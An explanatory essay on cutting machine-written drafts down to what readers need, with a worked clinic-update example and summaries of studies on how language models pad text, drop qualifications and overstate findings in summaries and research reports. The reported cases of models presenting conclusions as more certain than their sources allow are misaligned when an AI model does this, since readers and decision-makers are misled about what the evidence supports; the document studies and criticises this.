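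Audit trails, which are records that let someone check later what happened, also need to be complete. If an agent corrects 40 invoices, "Corrected 40 invoices" may be enough for a manager, but an auditor needs each invoice's number, the old and new amounts, and the reason for the change. The full record might run to several pages, but it takes readers little time because they look up one invoice and ignore the rest. The person who sets the task can ask for both a short summary for the manager and a complete record for the auditor.

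Instructions that someone must follow exactly need every step, even the obvious ones. "Restore last night's backup and restart the service" is only eight words long, but it doesn't tell the reader to stop the service first. If the service keeps writing to the database during the restore, it may damage the data. A list of twelve steps with the exact commands takes longer to read, but the reader doesn't have to work out what is missing.

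## Cutting a machine-written draft to what the reader needs

A model's draft usually contains text the reader doesn't need, even when the instructions are good. Cutting that text is mostly the sender's job, because doing it well requires knowing the reader and the facts behind the draft.

### A procedure for cutting

The sender needs the draft and the notes or documents that it came from.

1. Without looking at the draft, write down what the reader must know, decide or do. A sender who starts by rereading the draft tends to ask whether each sentence is true and well written, and padding is often both. Breck (2026), in *I Don’t Want to Read What You Didn’t Write*, lists questions that machine-written summaries of code changes leave him asking. Several suit any work document, such as what the work is for, how risky or urgent it is, and where the sender wants input.
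2. Put the items on that list first, beginning with anything the reader has to do. People who stop reading early will then have seen it.
3. Delete each remaining sentence in turn and ask what the reader loses. If the loss doesn't affect anything on the list, leave the sentence out. Removing whole sentences is safer than trimming words from all of them, which tends to make text too dense.
4. Merge repetitions. When the same fact appears twice in different words, the reader has to work out whether the difference matters. The sender can find out and keep the more exact version.
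5. Check every remaining claim against the notes, including small words such as "all", "will" and "if". Models often drop qualifications. Checking after cutting also means that there are fewer claims to check.
6. Restore definitions and connecting words. A deleted sentence may have explained a term, or shown that one event caused another.
7. Move supporting detail to a link or an attachment. Most readers will never open it, but those who do may need all of it.

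No one seems to have tested these steps as a complete procedure, though there is evidence on some of the problems they address.

### One update in three versions

Suppose a clinic is replacing its appointment-booking software, and the project manager has to update the heads of 20 departments. She gives a model a file of test results and these 31 words of notes:

> The launch will move from 2 March to 9 March if the retest goes well. Some repeat appointments had the wrong time (37 of 1,240). Departments need to send their lists to Priya by 25 February for checking. The old system will stay in use until the launch. Training is finished except in dermatology.

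The model writes a 180-word update. The left column of the table contains all of it, in order.

| Draft | What the manager does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I hope this message finds you well. I wanted to share a comprehensive update on the appointment-booking migration project." | Deletes both sentences | The subject line names the project |
| "Over the past two weeks, the team has made significant progress across several key workstreams." | Deletes it | It doesn't tell the reader what has changed |
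| "We have successfully copied 48,200 patient records from the old system to the new one." | Deletes it | Department heads don't need the figure |
| "During testing, we found that some repeat appointments may have the wrong time in the new system." | Shortens it and removes "may" | It explains the delay, and the tests found 37 definite errors |
| "This is not a setback; it is an opportunity to strengthen our data quality." | Deletes it | It adds no facts |
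| "Of 1,240 repeat appointments tested, 37 were wrong: 21 in physiotherapy, 9 in cardiology and 7 in dermatology." | Links to the test results instead | A few readers may want the breakdown |
| "As a result, the launch has moved from 2 March to 9 March." | Keeps it and adds the missing condition | The new date depends on a second test |
| "All departments have now completed their training." | Deletes it and writes to dermatology separately | It is false, because dermatology hasn't finished |
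| "Staff should continue to use the old system until the launch." | Keeps it, but changes the ending to "until we confirm the launch" | The date could move again |
| "Each department should also send Priya a list of its repeat appointments by 25 February so that her team can check them." | Moves it to the top and shortens it | It is the only task with a deadline |
| "In summary, the migration is progressing well, and we now expect to launch on 9 March." | Deletes it | It repeats the date, again without the condition |
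| "Please don't hesitate to reach out if you have any questions or concerns." | Deletes it | People know that they can reply |

The result has 52 words:

> Please send Priya a list of your department's repeat appointments by 25 February. Some have the wrong time in the new booking system, so the launch has moved from 2 March to 9 March at the earliest, depending on a second test. Keep using the old system until we confirm the launch.

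At 238 words a minute, the cut saves each reader about 32 seconds, or 11 minutes across the 20 departments. Correcting the two errors may matter more, because a department head couldn't have known that the new date was conditional or that another department's staff were still untrained. The manager could find both errors because she had the notes.

She could also cut too far and send nine words:

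> Repeat appts to Priya by 25/2. Launch now 9/3.

This version no longer asks for a list, so a reader might think Priya is taking over the appointments themselves. It doesn't give the reason for the request. It also omits the condition and the instruction about the old system, so a receptionist might switch systems on 9 March even if the second test has failed. A colleague used to American dates might read 9/3 as 3 September. Compared with the 52-word version, it saves each reader 11 seconds, but the total is less than four minutes, so two questions that each took two minutes would cancel the saving.

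### When to write from notes instead

Writing a short text may be quicker than cutting a model's draft. At the 20 words a minute assumed earlier, the manager could write 52 words in 2.6 minutes. Reading the model's draft takes 45 seconds, and she would still have to test the sentences, check the claims and rearrange what was left. A 2,000-word report would take 100 minutes to write at that speed, so a draft is more likely to save time.

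A sender should discard a machine-written draft if they can't say what the reader needs without looking at it, because they haven't yet worked out what to tell the reader. They should also discard it if they can't trace its main claims to anything they know, because checking it could mean doing the research again.

Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, would discard far more, because he objects to AI-written prose even when the model worked from detailed notes and a person edited the result. He argues that writing is an essential part of thinking, that AI prose is vague and wrong in ways that are hard to notice, and that passing it off as one's own misleads readers. He accepts AI for tightening a passage, as long as a person deliberately accepts or rejects each change.

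The argument about thinking is strong for a strategy or a research finding, where writing a sentence can expose a gap in the reasoning. It is weaker for the clinic's update, because the manager had settled what was happening before anyone wrote it. Grunewald limits his claim to substantive writing, though he includes memos and thoughtful emails.

Breck describes dividing the work differently for an academic paper. He wrote each paragraph himself and often had a model check it against the software's source code or records, which helped him find omissions and inaccuracies. When he had the model write from the same material, the only useful result was the abstract, which he used unchanged. This is one author's experience with one paper, but it suggests having a model check the claims even when a person does the writing.

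### What editors change and what models miss

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers edited model-written passages and sorted every edit into one of seven categories, including clichés, redundant exposition, awkward wording and a lack of specific detail. Editors can fix some of these faults by cutting, but fixing a lack of detail takes more words. The writers also scored each passage before and after editing, but because they were grading their own revisions, the scores are weak evidence of how much other readers would notice the changes.

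Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting what one has just said, often to replace it with something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, tested ways to suppress this habit in 72 Italian texts generated with three sizes of Claude model. Half of the texts were generated with a one-line instruction to avoid such phrasing. The table gives the number of these corrections per 10,000 words.

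| Kind of text | No instruction | With the instruction | Human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | about 14 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | about 12 |
| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | not measured |

The instruction reduced the models' use of the figure by 72 per cent in speeches, 70 per cent in essays and 48 per cent in promotional texts, though the last reduction could easily be due to chance. Averaged across models, the rate in speeches and essays came close to the human rate. But the two larger models overcorrected and stopped using the figure altogether, while the smallest undercorrected and used it about half as often as before.

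Stronger methods overcorrected more. In a smaller test, Boggia had a model rewrite finished drafts, which lowered the correction rate from 59.9 to zero. Generating six drafts and choosing the one with the fewest corrections lowered it to 20.9. Boggia also trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, which cut corrections by about 98 per cent. Running it at partial strength brought essays to almost exactly the human rate.

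Boggia argues that the human rate is a better target than zero, because some corrections are useful. For example, an engineer who reads "The fault is in the database, not the network" knows to stop checking the network. However, the samples were small, and the program that counted corrections was often wrong about human text, where most of the phrases it flagged were ordinary contrasts. Boggia checked only informally whether the adapter had preserved the meaning.

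Removing a stylistic habit also doesn't necessarily remove the padding. A model could turn the clinic's "This is not a setback; it is an opportunity to strengthen our data quality" into "This is an opportunity to strengthen our data quality". The revision removes the "not X; it is Y" pattern, but department heads still don't need the sentence.

A model asked to improve a draft may make it longer. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revise their own research reports without new evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna's reports became 1.6 times as long, and their score on expert-written checklists rose 0.4 points from 68.3. Claude Sonnet 5's reports became 1.5 times as long, and their score rose 1.1 points from 64.4. Neither score increase was statistically significant.

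When the models also received relevant passages from the sources, the scores rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, but the reports grew to two and nearly three times their original length. This suggests that a vague request to improve a draft is a poor way to shorten it. It doesn't show that models can't cut, because nobody had asked for shorter reports and checklists tend to reward coverage. To shorten a draft, a sender could give the model the list of what the reader needs, ask it to mark the sentences that don't contribute, and then decide which of those to cut.

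### Qualifications lost in model-made summaries

Asking a model to cut a draft amounts to asking for a summary. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that applied to a whole category without a quantifier, described results in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, a summary might change "the drug helped 60 per cent of patients in the trial" to "the drug helps patients".

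Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows the same count for four models, each of which wrote 100 summaries.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. When models summarised full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as when human experts did. These rates overstate the harm, since a change of tense is often harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The models are also old; the newest is from early 2025.

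Singha Roy and colleagues provide newer figures for a harder task, writing a report from many sources. They call a claim smoothed if it is more decisive than the cited documents justify. For each of a report's main conclusions, one model looked for supporting passages in the cited documents and another looked for limits and counterevidence. A third then scored the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant materially overstated.

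| System | Claims scoring 3 or more, on the largest set of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

A human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 per cent of the claims that the judge model had scored that high, so the true rates may be lower. The ranking could also differ for a summary of a single document. Some of the overstatements, like the clinic's "All departments", turned a result from one setting into a general rule. Others combined separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested, or used words such as "definitively".

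The models overstated claims partly because they had hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, and both relied on search extracts for the rest. When the models received the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated claims fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less. The improved reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, and at least some of the extra words were qualifications that readers needed.

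A summary can also leave out whole facts and still be too long. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations. Overall, GPT-5's summaries kept 81.7 per cent of the key facts, and the conversations supported 96.4 per cent of its claims. In its summaries of meetings, only 63.6 per cent of sentences contained a key fact.

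The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and their only instruction was to summarise the conversation. With no reader or purpose specified, they had to guess what mattered. Another model chose most of the key facts, and a real reader might have chosen others.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rank human summaries alongside those of five models. The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. The models were ahead mainly in fluency. People rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, but less coherent than those by two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries were also shorter. The models followed the order of the source more closely, so a sender who uses one to shorten a draft may still have to move the main point to the top.

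Omissions are harder to notice than inventions, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' records. Most were positive. The physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information, but one invention was serious: the summary described a patient's "moderate" heart-valve disease as "severe".

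Qualifications may be easy to lose for several reasons. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models interpreted statements without words such as "some" or "most" more broadly than their authors may have intended. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. In those fields, a model that sees only the abstract therefore starts from a text that makes the result look more certain.

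Abstracts may be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, though this doesn't show that the models were responsible. Some lost hedges don't matter. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), compressing video transcripts mainly removed speakers' conversational hesitation. A reader may not need "I suppose", but cutting "depending on a second test" could lead a clinic to switch systems too early.

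### Who should do the cutting

The clinic's manager could edit the draft, leave the recipients to summarise it, or send them her notes. The times in the table assume 20 recipients who read 238 words a minute, five minutes of editing by the manager, and 15 seconds for each recipient to get a 52-word summary. The five minutes and the 15 seconds are illustrative.

| What the manager sends | Total time | The two errors in the draft |
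|---|---|---|
| The 180-word draft, which everyone reads | 15 minutes | Every recipient receives them |
| The 180-word draft, which each recipient's model summarises | 9 minutes | Each summary may repeat them |
| The edited 52-word version | 9 minutes | The manager has corrected them |
| Her 31 words of notes | 3 minutes | The notes never contained them |

Editing by the sender and summaries by the recipients take the same time in this example only because of the numbers chosen. Each additional recipient adds 13 seconds if the manager edits and 28 if recipients make their own summaries, so editing takes less time when the list is long, and separate summaries take less time when there are only a few recipients.

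Separate summaries also differ from one another. If each had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the request for a list, close to GPT-5's rate for key facts in conversations, about four of the 20 department heads wouldn't see it. A model would probably do better with a 180-word email than with a long meeting. But Priya would still have to chase the missing lists, and nobody would know which departments had received which version.

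The advantage of a recipient's model is that the recipient can tell it what they need. The manager can't write 20 versions of a 40-page report, but the head of cardiology can ask a model what the report means for cardiology and then check the pages it cites. Summaries made by recipients' models therefore suit long documents with varied readers, provided the sender has already checked the facts.

Will Schweitzer, chief executive of the publishing-technology company Silverchair, holds senders responsible for every word they send. In *We own every word we send* (2026), he asks his staff to edit carefully, whether or not they typed the words themselves. Silverchair uses AI heavily, and he isn't asking anyone to use it less.

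Sending the notes is the quickest option in the table, and it avoids the risk of the model adding or losing something. But the listed time is right only if recipients immediately understand abbreviations such as "exc. derm". A colleague on the project would, but a new department head might have to ask. The notes also include a comment on dermatology's training that the manager may not want to send to everyone.

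A prompt can be even less suitable to send than notes. It may consist mostly of instructions to the model, and may depend on files the recipient doesn't have. Breck points out that the person who wrote the prompt knows the constraints and the source material, so they can skim the output and quickly judge what is relevant. The recipient lacks that context, and the prompt usually wouldn't supply it. Sending notes works best between people who share the background. For anyone else, the sender can write a short version and attach the notes.

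### Expanding a text and compressing it again

If the manager's model expands 31 words of notes to 180 and a recipient's model cuts those to about 50, the recipient gets a text not much longer than the notes. Even so, each step can remove or alter facts, and the second model has no record of what the first one changed.

Information theory makes part of this precise. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies a result called the data processing inequality to summaries. Let X be the original text, Z a compressed version made from it, and A the answer to some later question. Then

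I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

where I(A; X) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about A. A summary can preserve the information that bears on a question or lose some of it, but it can't add any. The same holds for expansion. If Y is the draft that a model makes from the notes, and Z is a summary of that draft, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X)

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the launch on 9 March is certain. The notes include the condition "if retest OK", but the draft omits it, so no summary of the draft can reliably answer the question, however good the model is. The inequality assumes that each step uses only the previous text. A model can also add true general knowledge, such as what a repeat appointment is, but it can only guess at missing facts about this project.

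Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured such losses in an extreme case. They passed a 195-word news article through a chain of 100 model calls, each of which received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts. They tracked 26 facts, quotations and qualifications from the article. After 100 steps, the text had about 50 words and contained an average of 8.8 of these items. The place name always remained, but half of the hedged statements were gone after one step. When a model then rewrote the final message for a human reader, the average number of items rose by only 0.1.

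The experiment used only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and ran for 100 steps, more than any office memo would go through. The early losses are more relevant to ordinary use. Most of the missing items disappeared within the first 20 steps, and hedges were among the first to go. In a separate test, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very cautious to very confident. After 100 steps, they all expressed nearly the same moderate confidence, so a reader could hardly tell from the wording which claims had been tentative.

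In the accompanying experiments, people found text that had passed through the chain more credible and polished than the original, although they recalled fewer facts from it.

Repeated compression can do more damage than a single cut, even with newer models. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), AI agents passed what they had learned to their successors in notes of at most 300 characters. Successors did somewhat worse with a note written from the full record than with the record itself, and worse still when each agent had only its predecessor's note and its own experience to write from. On the tasks examined, repeated compression accounted for 70 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's total loss and 82 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's. These agents were learning about unfamiliar environments, which is harder than relaying a date, but the result supports writing each new summary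 from the original notes instead of from the last summary.

Breck describes commenting on someone's proposal and receiving an AI-generated summary of his own comments in reply. He had to read it, but it contained nothing he hadn't written himself.

### Shah's case for AI that removes text

Shah (2026), in *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading*, argues for what he calls subtractive AI. He compares text to food, which was scarce for most of history and then became so plentiful that the abundance caused its own diseases. Generative AI has made text almost free to produce, while people can read no more than before. Shah argues that incentives currently reward everyone for producing text, and that someone has to work on the reading side. He doesn't think the answer is for people to write less out of guilt.

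Cutting the draft could help in the clinic's case if the manager did it before sending the update. A tool with access to her notes could flag the repeated date, the closing pleasantries and the claim about training, and she could decide whether to keep each one. The 20 recipients would then get the same short text. But the sender has to choose to use the tool, and has little to gain from saving other people's time.

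A tool on the recipient's side can shorten a draft without the sender's cooperation, but it has less information. It can remove repetition and pleasantries fairly safely. To remove more, it needs information about what the recipient will have to do, and it can't restore a condition missing from the text it receives. If such tools became widespread, senders might also have even less reason to be brief, since they would expect a machine to shorten the text.

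Software can also reduce reading effort without deleting anything. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) proposes fading the less important words so that readers can skim the rest. If the software misjudges a word, the reader can still see it and recover the meaning, whereas a summary doesn't show which phrases it has left out. Fading could help a reader skim past the pleasantries in the clinic's original draft, but the reader would still believe that every department had finished its training.
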